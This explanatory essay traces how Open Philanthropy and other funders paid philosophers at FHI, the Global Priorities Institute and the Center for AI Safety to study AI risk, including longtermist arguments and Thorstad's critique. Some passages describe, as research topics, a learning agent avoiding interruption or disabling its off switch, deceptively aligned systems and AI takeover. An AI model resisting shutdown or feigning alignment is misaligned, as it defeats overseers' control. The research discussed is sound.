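# Philanthropic fellowships, grants and essay prizes that brought philosophers into AI risk research

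## Why funders paid philosophers to study AI risk

Since the late 2010s, a few philanthropic funders have paid academic philosophers to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The money went to a research institute at the University of Oxford, a fellowship at a San Francisco nonprofit, individual philosophers and essay prize winners. Most of it came from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The philosophers mostly wrote arguments about what goals an AI system might pursue, whether it could have interests of its own, and how much people alive today should sacrifice to make a distant catastrophe less likely.

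### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Roughly speaking, Open Philanthropy chose the grants and Good Ventures paid for them. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the staff as working "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of the organisation's history. The fellowship was also funded this way. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists the grant as a February 2023 award recommended by Open Philanthropy.

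The organisation has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Other donors supplied a little over $100 million in 2024, but Coefficient Giving (2025) describes its work with them as recent, so nearly all the money came from one couple during the years when most of the philosophy programs started.

Coefficient Giving picks causes by their importance, by how little philanthropic money they already attract, and by how much more money could achieve. It has funded AI safety since 2015. It argues that AI companies will spend too little on safety if left to themselves, because they benefit immediately from faster progress while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly fall on other people (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In the same statement, it concedes that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are of little use for judging individual grants when the goal is something like reducing the probability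 of a global catastrophe, so staff rely more on qualitative judgement. This is especially true of philosophy grants, since nobody can calculate how much a journal article reduces the risk of disaster.

### Longtermism and existential risk

Philosophers had supplied part of the reasoning for this spending. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one.

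*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an early argument for caring so much about extinction. The resources of the reachable universe could support an enormous number of lives. Settling space sooner would allow more of them, but a delay would lose only a small fraction, whereas extinction would lose them all. Anyone who thinks the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it should therefore put safety well ahead of settling space quickly.

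The calculation uses expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the future could hold $N$ lives, an act that lowers the probability of extinction by $\delta$ saves $\delta N$ lives in expectation. To take illustrative numbers, a reduction of one in a million with ten trillion future lives at stake would save ten million lives in expectation. Critics can object that the value of lives may not simply add up, or that perhaps a tiny chance of a vast payoff should not dominate a decision. It's also unclear how anyone would estimate $\delta$.

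Longtermism doesn't explain every grant. Someone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years can worry about it for the sake of people already alive. Open Philanthropy filed the programs under different headings. It funded the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research centre in philosophy and economics that studied how to do the most good, as part of its support for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others. It listed the fellowship grant under risks from advanced AI.

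### The earlier route through Oxford

Before these programs, a philosopher who wanted to work on AI risk had few places to go. The best known was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Its history comes largely from an insider, Anders Sandberg (2024), who warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his account "will not be unbiased". He credits the institute's existence to James Martin, a technology author who had paid to create an interdisciplinary school at Oxford and provided the institute's initial funding through that school.

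At first the institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and AI was not its main subject. A European Union grant paid for work on the ethics of human enhancement, and members felt they had to write about less relevant topics to pay the bills. The turn to AI was partly accidental. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew so long that it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom and his colleagues also gave the field two ideas that many later papers defend or attack. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

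Open Philanthropy became the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute's relationship with the Faculty later broke down. The Faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds", though the Faculty may well see the matter differently.

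At its peak the institute had about 40 staff from several disciplines, and it tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. This helped people who were willing to leave the usual path of a philosophy career, but there were few of them. Sandberg recalls that job candidates often seemed too attached to narrow topics. In 2018 the institute responded with a two-year program for young researchers and with doctoral scholarships. This was field-building, which means spending to enlarge and shape a research community as well as to pay for particular results. Sandberg says it starts with persuading other researchers that a topic deserves study and showing that they can make progress on it, and goes on to research agendas, new organisations and further funding. The later programs brought field-building into philosophy departments.

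### The stated case for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit for AI safety research and field-building, makes the most explicit argument for recruiting philosophers. On its *About Us* page, it calls the field's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and says that philosophers are particularly fit to clarify them. According to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, a philosopher should find a confusion in the AI safety literature, break it down through conceptual analysis, and publish the result so that researchers and decision-makers can adjust their strategies. One sample question is whether, and how, advanced AI could pose an existential risk.

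CAIS calls this activity conceptual AI safety research, meaning work that clarifies concepts and tests arguments about AI risk rather than experimenting on models. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* instead defines conceptual research as work whose quality is hard to judge by empirical feedback or formal methods, and treats philosophy as only one part of it. Carlsmith also argues that philosophy matters because AI systems will meet situations unlike those in their training, and somebody has to decide how existing concepts and practices should extend to those situations.

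Engineers can easily give a machine an off switch, but what it would mean for a learning machine to be *safely interruptible* is a harder, conceptual question. A robot might earn a reward for every box it carries in from a yard, while a supervisor stops it whenever it rains. Each interruption reduces the robot's reward, so over time it may learn to avoid the yard or disable the switch. If interruptions increased its reward, it might learn to provoke them.

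Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proposed a formal definition. Roughly, the agent should come to behave as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it. They then proved that some standard learning methods already meet the condition and that others need only a small change. The difference lies in how a method updates $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, the method called Q-learning moves its estimate towards

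$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The maximum refers to the best action available next, whatever the agent in fact does. A method called Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next. If the supervisor forces that action, the interruption leaks into Sarsa's estimate and the agent may learn to avoid it. In Q-learning it doesn't leak in this way.

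The proof doesn't settle whether this is the right definition. An agent that ignores interruptions won't resist being switched off, but it also has no reason to repair a broken off switch. Whether "safely interruptible" should require it to do so depends on what people want from the concept, which more data about robots and boxes won't reveal.

The example supports CAIS's case that conceptual work matters, but it doesn't show that philosophers must do it. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had an email address at Oxford's philosophy faculty, but he is a mathematician by training. CAIS's own evidence is that three philosophers, Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers, helped to develop the field. Bostrom plainly fits, but CAIS doesn't say what the other two contributed. Railton is a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan,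 and Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness. The list comes from recruitment material, which shouldn't be expected to give a careful history.

The complaint about unclear concepts has better support, since people still disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field covers all efforts to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, including bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy, which many people have treated as marginal to it. A funder who accepts that view would have to compare a project on privacy with one on runaway superintelligence on their merits.

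### The subfields involved

Most of the philosophers in these programs came from analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments, which emphasizes explicit argument and often uses formal methods. Six of its subfields come up repeatedly.

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Its standard rule is to maximise expected value, and much of the debate concerns cases where following that rule seems strange. For AI, the question is often which preferences to design into a system so that it does useful work and still lets people switch it off. Future Impact Group's *AI Philosophy*, which sets out research projects and their leaders, lists the philosopher Elliott Thornley of GPI as working on "constructive decision theory".

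Normative ethics is the study of what makes actions right or wrong. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, whereas deontologists hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. The dispute becomes practical once somebody proposes to build moral rules into a machine.

Population ethics deals with choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. A central question is whether creating a happy person is good or neutral. If it is neutral, most of the loss that Bostrom attributes to extinction doesn't count, because people who never exist are not worse off for it. This makes population ethics unusually important to longtermists.

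Philosophers of mind ask what thoughts, desires and conscious experiences are, and which things can have them. Their answers bear on whether an AI system has goals in any serious sense, and on AI wellbeing, which is whether things can go well or badly for the system itself.

Philosophy of language concerns meaning, reference and communication. Its old problems now apply to chatbots too. Philosophers can ask whether a chatbot means anything by the fluent sentences it produces, and whether it can assert something or lie.

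Formal epistemology uses probability theory and logic to study rational belief. It matters here because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg described a difficulty in estimating such risks. When an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the expert's theory or calculation contains a mistake is probably far larger, so the stated figure can't be taken at face value.

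### What the different awards buy

A prize buys a finished text. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy opened a contest for essays that might change its own views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. This is a different motive from CAIS's, since the grantmaker was asking for objections to the beliefs that guided its spending. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions, of which six won. Such a contest is cheap for the funder, who pays nothing for work that fails to impress. The authors carry that risk, and the judges know each essay's conclusion before they decide. (They say that they rewarded some entries whose conclusions they rejected.)

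A grant to an individual pays for a project that the researcher has not yet carried out, usually while they hold an existing post. Open Philanthropy and others have made such grants. The University of Oxford's *Dr Linda Eggert named AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2024) describes an award from Schmidt Sciences, the organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and his wife Wendy. Its AI2050 program set aside up to $5.5 million for its 2023 cohort of early-career fellows, in fields from computer science to philosophy. The funder judges a plan and a track record, and the project may produce results that neither the funder nor the researcher expected.

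A residential fellowship pays for months of a philosopher's time. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks 2022) offered philosophers paid places at CAIS from January to August 2023. When a doctoral student asked in the comments whether fellows could continue their own research, the organisers replied that the fellowship was full-time and that unrelated work would have to wait for evenings and weekends. A fellowship can therefore redirect people who had never written about AI, though it interrupts their existing work.

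A grant to an institute pays salaries for several years. The Open Philanthropy grant to GPI ran for five years and was to pay for three early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. The funder has little say over individual papers after making the grant, although its choice of institute already favours certain questions. The university also has a say because it controls the posts. The Future of Humanity Institute left a large part of its £13.3 million grant unspent because its host faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped hiring altogether.

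## The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) became part of the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in January 2018. In an update that year, GPI listed seven topics on which its staff had formed working groups, including longtermism, attitudes to risk, long-run economic growth and coordination between donors. AI was not among them. It became a subject of its own about five years later, after the institute's philosophers had spent years arguing about the value of the far future.

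### The grants

Open Philanthropy lists six general-support grants to GPI, totaling about $17.6 million. As of November 2025, it listed none after October 2023.

| Award date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | Five years of support, including three research fellows |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | More early-career research fellows |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | Four years of general support |
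| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | Two years of general support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operating costs, in two grants |

The 2018 figure includes a supplement from August 2019. The 2018 grant was meant to pay for three non-tenured fellows, so it funded fixed-term posts, not a permanent chair. The 2020 grant funded more posts of the same kind. According to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*, the stated purpose had changed to running costs by 2023, and part of the money went through a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation.

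Open Philanthropy also explained its support differently over time. It attributed the first grant to its interest in effective altruism, the 2021 grant to its wish for more research on humanity's long-run future, and the later ones to its work on global catastrophic risks. It did not mention AI in any of these explanations.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages for GPI reveal very little about any doubts it had. The 2018 page, *Global Priorities Institute*, contains no reservations, and GPI's staff reviewed it before publication. In 2020 Open Philanthropy referred to the "basic pros and cons" in its past write-ups, without repeating them, and explained that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Neither page gives a criterion for judging whether the grant had failed.

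The funder and the institute were also close intellectually. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 grant for Open Philanthropy, was himself a philosopher of the long-run future. Greaves (2020), in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020*, names him and Bostrom as the main predecessors of GPI's argument for longtermism, and lists a GPI working paper by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, a GPI researcher. An archived June 2022 version of the Global Priorities Institute's staff page, *Our team*, lists Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy analyst, on the board of advisors.

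In its first annual report, the Global Priorities Institute reported receiving £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy since its founding and £3 million from other private donors. The following year, Open Philanthropy granted another £2.5 million and the other donors gave £0.6 million.

### Staff, students and visitors

GPI hired its first postdoctoral researchers in 2018, and until the autumn of 2020 all of them were philosophers. Greaves, the founding director and an Oxford philosopher, then announced four more: Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad in philosophy, and Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick in economics. By late 2021 the institute had 15 full-time researchers.

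When recruiting in 2020, the institute was "particularly interested" in moral philosophy and decision theory, according to the Australasian Association of Philosophy's *Research positions at the Oxford University Global Priorities Institute* (2020). For posts starting in September 2021, it added epistemology and social and political philosophy. PhilJobs' *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy*, an advertisement for a post starting in 2023, left the specialisation open, so people from other subfields could apply. Later staff lists include Patrick Butlin and Brad Saad, who write about consciousness and AI.

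Thorstad, for example, was an early hire. He had just finished a doctorate at Harvard and works on bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited time and information should think, according to MINT Lab's *David Thorstad*. Elliott Thornley held one of the institute's scholarships as an Oxford doctoral student and then became a postdoctoral fellow there.

Fellows had a good deal of freedom. The Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) offered a four-year contract and a salary between £42,149 and £50,296. It required the fellow to spend at least half their time on topics from GPI's research agenda, which they would also help to set. In practice the focus could be narrower, and during 2018–19 every researcher had at least one project centrally related to longtermism. The institute chose this focus itself, but a young philosopher on a fixed-term contract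 would have noticed which questions it valued.

Student funding went first to Oxford. The Parfit Scholarship, named after the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, gave doctoral students in philosophy £21,000 a year and a desk at the institute. A separate prize let Oxford graduate students spend a term there on their own project.

Students from other universities could visit for the summer. In 2019 the institute hosted 14 early-career researchers for up to about eight weeks. Each worked with a member of staff on a project from GPI's agenda, often one unrelated to their earlier work. Ten senior academics also visited that year. GPI cancelled the 2020 programme because of the pandemic, and later merged it with a fellowship from the Forethought Foundation, a separate organisation that supported the same field. The combined programme offered four weeks in Oxford, a supervisor, travel and accommodation,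 and a stipend of £5,000 for most students. The foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists Adam Gibbons, a doctoral student in political philosophy at Rutgers, in the 2020 intake.

These schemes cost much less than a postdoctoral post and reached departments that would never have hired a specialist in the far future. It's hard to say how many visitors kept working on the subject, but Joe Carlsmith did. The Global Priorities Institute quotes him among its past visitors in *Current job openings* and put his later essay on existential risk from power-seeking AI on its reading list.

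### The case for strong longtermism

GPI's best-known argument appears in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. They circulated the paper in 2019, revised it in 2021 and published it in 2025. The first version of its thesis is that, in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best *ex ante*, meaning given what the agent can know when choosing, will be among the few whose expected effects on the very long-run future are best.

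The argument in the 2021 version starts from estimates of the number of future lives. The main estimate is $10^{24}$, with a low one of $10^{18}$ and a restricted one of $10^{14}$. The restricted estimate is about what humanity would reach with ten billion lives per century for a million years, and it is still more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive.

A large future matters to a decision only if the decision can affect it predictably. Most effects fade or become impossible to trace within a few decades. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that tend to last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case because it is irreversible. Another example would be a world government or powerful AI system that fixed its values in place for millions of years.

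They then compare what money buys. Bednets against malaria save a life for roughly $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. For AI they adopt figures that they regard as cautious. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert 1% of those catastrophes. The spending then lowers the risk by

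$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5},$$

which is $10^{-12}$ for every $100. Multiplied by $10^{24}$ lives, that comes to a trillion lives in expectation. On the restricted estimate it comes to 100 lives, still 4,000 times as many as bednets save.

The argument then extends from a single good option to all good options. Suppose the best short-term option is worth 1 unit, and another option is worth 100 units in the far future and does no harm in the near term. Any option within 10% of the best must then be worth at least 90 units. At most 1 of those can come from near-term benefits, so at least 89 must come from the far future. An agent who wants to do nearly as much good as possible must therefore choose an option mainly for its long-run effects.

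The argument depends mostly on the claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes, which no one has measured. Greaves and MacAskill can correctly reply that, on their main estimate, the argument would hold even if the true figure were thousands of times smaller. But the figure could also be zero, or even negative if, for example, the spending sped up dangerous research. If it were negative, a large future would magnify the harm.

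Much of GPI's other early work examined objections to this argument, and its own staff raised several of them.

Christian Tarsney asked whether the future is too hard to predict for the longtermist argument to work. His answer depends mainly on how likely unrelated events are to wipe out the difference an action made. If that chance is $\rho$ each year, the difference lasts $1/\rho$ years on average, which is a century at 1% and a million years at one in a million. Tarsney found that longtermism still does well if people simply maximise expected value. On some views of the world, however, its advantage comes almost entirely from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

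Beckstead and Thomas showed that it is surprisingly hard to reject fanaticism, the willingness to act on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Imagine a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 10,000 swaps that each looked like an improvement, the holder has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once. To avoid this result, a theory of choice must either reject one of the swaps, though it offers ten times as many years for slightly more risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas found all of these options hard to accept. Their paper helps the longtermist a little by showing that the alternatives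 to fanaticism also have problems, but it doesn't make the final gamble look any wiser.

**Population ethics.** If creating happy people is neutral, most of those $10^{24}$ lives add nothing to the total. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can also affect how well future generations live, whoever they turn out to be. This preserves a case for longtermism but changes what it recommends. Work on the values of a lasting AI-run order would still qualify, but work that only prevents extinction would lose much of its value.

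The best act may not be one that anyone is obliged to perform. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to do something close to the best when the stakes are very high and acting doesn't require breaking a serious moral rule or making an extreme sacrifice. Andreas Mogensen, also at GPI, argued in a paper summarised in the institute's first annual report that there are strong grounds for rejecting this principle. The paper's title refers to the non-identity problem. Large choices today affect who will be born, so the people living in a worse future often can't complain that a different choice would have been better for *them*. A duty to rescue millions of existing people may not carry over to such cases.

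### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad accepted more of the longtermist's framework than most critics do. His paper "Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils" adds up value across centuries and uses expected value throughout. He published a version in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023 as "High Risk, Low Reward". (Open Philanthropy also paid him to review work on AI risk.)

Many people who want to spend more on preventing catastrophe believe that the danger is great, and might put the chance that humanity destroys itself this century at 20%. Thorstad calls this attitude pessimism, and he pointed out that it weakens the case that prevention has astronomical value. If every century is that dangerous, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this one, so preventing a catastrophe now would save only a short future.

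In the simplest version, each century that humanity survives is worth $v$, and each carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The chance of surviving the first $n$ centuries is $(1-r)^n$, so the expected value of the future is

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \cdots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises from $1-r$ to $1-(1-f)r$, an increase of $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus the expected value of everything afterwards:

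$$v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}.$$

The reduction is therefore worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The gain does not depend on the risk $r$. With $r = 20\%$ and $f = 10\%$, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%, and the expected value of the future rises from $4v$ to $4.1v$. With $r = 2\%$, the risk falls from 2% to 1.8%, and the value rises from $49v$ to $49.1v$. In both cases the gain is a tenth of one century's value. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but the future being protected is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

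Thorstad also tried assumptions that are kinder to the longtermist. If each century is better than the last, so that the second is worth $2v$, the third $3v$ and so on, the gain becomes $fv/r$. That's $0.5v$ at a risk of 20% and $5v$ at 2%. If the action cuts the risk in every future century by the same fraction, the gain is

$$\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{v}{r},$$

or about $0.56v$ at 20% and $5.6v$ at 2%. The gains are bigger under both assumptions, but now pessimism actively reduces them.

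#### If the danger soon passes

The result changes a great deal if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are safe. Longtermists call this a time of perils. Let the risk be $r$ for $N$ centuries, counting this one, and then fall for good to a much lower level $\ell$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is then worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{1-\ell}{\ell}\,v.$$

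The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed $fv$. The second covers the safe centuries, and it grows as $\ell$ falls but shrinks with each extra dangerous century humanity must survive first. The gains below again assume $r = 20\%$ and $f = 10\%$.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| This century only | $2v$ | $20v$ | $200v$ |
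| 5 centuries | $0.9v$ | $8.3v$ | $82v$ |
| 10 centuries | $0.4v$ | $2.8v$ | $27v$ |
| 20 centuries | $0.1v$ | $0.4v$ | $3v$ |

If the risk fell to zero, the second term would grow without limit, and the value would depend only on how long people could survive in the universe. So a longtermist can recover an astronomical value only by claiming that the risk will fall soon and to a very low level. Even a fall from 20% to 1% gives at most twice the value of a century.

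Thorstad doubted the usual reasons for expecting such a fall, which are that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, or that people will settle other planets. Each of these might help somewhat, but the risk per century has to fall by a factor of 2,000 to match the right-hand column of the table. A colony on Mars, for example, would protect well against an asteroid, but it's less obvious why it would stop an engineered disease that travellers could carry or a hostile AI that could follow them.

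#### Replies

The most direct reply is that if people build a superintelligent AI system that shares their values, it might suppress most other dangers, perhaps this century. Much of the worry about AI concerns a single dangerous transition, followed by either disaster or lasting safety. Thorstad partly answers this reply in another GPI paper, "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", where he argues that runaway self-improvement is less likely than its proponents think, because good ideas become harder to find and a process can only go as fast as its slowest step. Even if he's wrong, a very capable AI system wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk to one in 10,000 per century, and it might create new risks.

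Another reply is that nobody has to be sure the danger will pass. Someone who gives only a 1% probability to five dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% should add 1% of $82v$, or $0.82v$, to the value of prevention, which is eight times what the constant-risk model gives. Thorstad's opponents can say that nobody should be 99% confident about conditions five centuries from now. This seems partly right, but it makes the case depend on a small probability of a huge benefit, which brings back the problem that Beckstead and Thomas described.

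A funder can also accept the result and still fund the work, because a tenth of a century of human life is a great deal. In a paper on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, Carl Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending than governments now undertake. As an illustration, lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 330 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point saves 330,000 lives in expectation. If the government values a life at $10 million, it should be willing to pay up to $3.3 trillion for that reduction, even without counting future generations.

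In Thorstad's model, with a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, or about 50 billion lives on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Spending $100 on reducing AI risk then saves 0.05 lives, only twice as many as spending it on bednets. This assumes a 0.1% risk from AI, and a pessimist would put it much higher. If the risk is 10% and $1 billion still averts 1% of AI catastrophes, the same $100 saves 5 lives, or 200 times as many as bednets. So Thorstad's model removes the trillions but does not necessarily change which cause ranks first. The ranking depends on how much the money reduces the risk, and philosophers have little to add on that question.

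### The turn to AI

The institute took up AI gradually. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt, an economist who succeeded Greaves as director, described work on AI as a possibility still under discussion. She put more empirical research and a larger economics network ahead of it, and wrote that the existing teams were "looking into" whether they could usefully contribute.

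The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda that cites work up to 2023, calls AI a new focus area and divides it into catastrophic risk, the trajectory of civilisation, and digital minds.

The agenda's part on catastrophic risk covers extinction, the loss of human control and long-lived dictatorships that rely on AI. It calls for philosophers to build threat models, which are careful accounts of how a harm could come about. It also calls for decision theorists to model how advanced systems would behave, and for ethicists to work out what an "aligned" system should be aligned with, since people's preferences conflict and so do moral theories. Its questions include how likely deceptive alignment is and how anyone could detect it. A deceptively aligned system pretends to have the goals its trainers want so that it can pursue other goals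 later.

The second part of the agenda covers lasting changes other than catastrophe. GPI's work on the long-run future applied directly to these, because if an AI system might preserve one set of values for ages, a mistake about population ethics or decision theory could become permanent. Philosophers might respond by trying to find the right values first or by looking for ways to postpone the choice, and the agenda leaves both options open.

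Digital minds raise the opposite worry, that people will wrong the machines. The agenda covers how to treat a system whose moral status is uncertain and whether safety measures could harm it. Giving the vote to programs that can copy themselves at will would also pose a problem for democracies.

Two statements in the agenda are relevant to the suspicion that the funder had bought a conclusion. GPI wrote that it was just as interested in careful arguments against these risks as in arguments for them, and that nobody needs to be a longtermist to care about the risks, citing Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument. Thorstad's papers give the first statement some credibility, since he wrote them at the institute and the agenda cites him. But the agenda takes many of its questions from people already worried about AI, including Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, whose reports it cites several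 times.

The philosophy section of the publication list on the Global Priorities Institute's closing page has 40 items on future generations and existential risk, 27 on decision theory and related ethics, 13 on risks from AI, and nine on digital minds. None of the 13 items on AI risk has a date before 2023. The list includes work by affiliates and outside authors in the working paper series. Thornley wrote or co-wrote four of the 13, all on agents that would accept being shut down. Adam Bales, the assistant director for philosophy, also wrote or co-wrote four.

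### Would AI avoid exploitation?

Bales's "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" (2023) is a good example of how GPI's training in decision theory could be applied to AI. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that the system is an expected utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a number, a utility, to every outcome and always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. This is alarming because a maximiser with slightly wrong goals would pursue them as far as it could. But it isn't obvious why a real AI system would be like that, since engineers don't normally write a utility function into a language model.

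One popular answer says that any sufficiently advanced system will end up this way. It has two premises:

1. Advanced AI will avoid exploitation, because a system that others can reliably cheat isn't very advanced.
2. An agent that avoids exploitation must act as if it were maximising expected utility.

The second premise relies on what decision theorists call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry in exchange for the apple and a penny, and the agent accepts. The agent then trades the cherry and a penny for a banana, and the banana and a penny for the original apple. It is now three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher utility than itself. Decision theorists have constructed similar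 money pumps for other departures from expected utility theory.

Bales set out this argument and concluded that it fails, though he thought the way it fails was instructive.

Thornley's proposal for shutdown uses agents with gaps in their preferences. Such an agent might be unable to rank a holiday against a piano, even when £10 is added to the piano. If it found the two equally good, the £10 would tip the balance. The agent could swap the piano and £10 for the holiday, then swap the holiday for the piano alone, losing £10. It would refuse the second swap if it followed a rule of never accepting something worse than an option it had already turned down. With this rule, no trader can drain its money through a series of swaps, even though no single set of utilities describes its preferences.

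An agent can also be exploitable without ever being exploited. A money pump needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences and can offer the right trades in the right order. An AI system might have a flaw that would make it lose everything to such a trader, but never meet one. Commercial pressure gives developers reason to remove flaws that cause trouble in practice, but it won't obviously remove those that cause trouble only in a philosopher's example. The first premise is plausible if "avoid exploitation" means not losing out in the situations a system will probably face, but the second premise needs it to mean avoiding loss in every possible situation.

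The conclusion may also be weaker than it seems, because whether an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. The fruit trader's victim looks irrational if the outcomes are just fruit and pennies. But if each outcome also includes the alternative, as in "a cherry when the alternative was an apple", a utility function will fit almost anything the agent does. On that reading the argument succeeds, but it no longer gives a reason to expect that the AI will pursue a goal relentlessly, which was why maximisers seemed worrying.

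None of this shows that advanced AI is safe. A system with incomplete preferences might still seize resources, and training could produce a system that pursues a goal relentlessly for reasons unrelated to money pumps. Bales undercut one argument for expecting dangerous goals, that competence alone guarantees a maximiser. People who expect such goals have to argue instead from how developers train these systems, which requires evidence as well as decision theory.

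Bales made a similar distinction in "AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment" (2024). He conceded that philosophers are often badly placed to estimate how likely a takeover is, and asked instead what it would mean for AI to gain power and for humanity to lose it. The first can happen without the second. A chess program, for example, may become more capable without leaving anyone able to do less. Anyone who forecasts that AI will become powerful therefore still has to argue that people will lose power.

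### The closure

GPI closed at the end of July 2025. On its closing page, the institute gave no reason. It described seven years of papers, 20 academic workshops and a summer program, and said it hoped interested researchers would continue the work.

The institute had become less active before then. It offered no new scholarships in 2024 and ran no summer fellowship that year, although it planned one for June and July 2025. Open Philanthropy's last listed grant dates from October 2023. These facts don't establish that the money ran out. The three grants from August 2022 to October 2023 came to nearly $7.9 million, and other donors also supported the institute. GPI's account contains no evidence of a quarrel like the one between the Future of Humanity Institute and the same Faculty.

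Of its philosophers, Barrett and Thorstad were already assistant professors at Vanderbilt University, and Tarsney was a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. Greaves had stepped down as director in 2022 but remained a professor at Oxford. A late GPI staff page, *Our team*, still lists nine philosophers on the leadership and research teams, including Bales, MacAskill, Mogensen, Saad and Thornley, but it lists no director. GPI's closing page doesn't record where they went next.

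## The Center for AI Safety's 2023 Philosophy Fellowship

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) brought twelve philosophers to San Francisco for seven months, a much shorter stay than the several years the Global Priorities Institute gave philosophers in a university faculty. CAIS was willing to take people who had never worked on AI. Its founder was Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher with a doctorate from Berkeley. CAIS had fourteen employees and collaborators when it was recruiting the fellows, so the philosophers nearly doubled the number of people involved.

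### The offer

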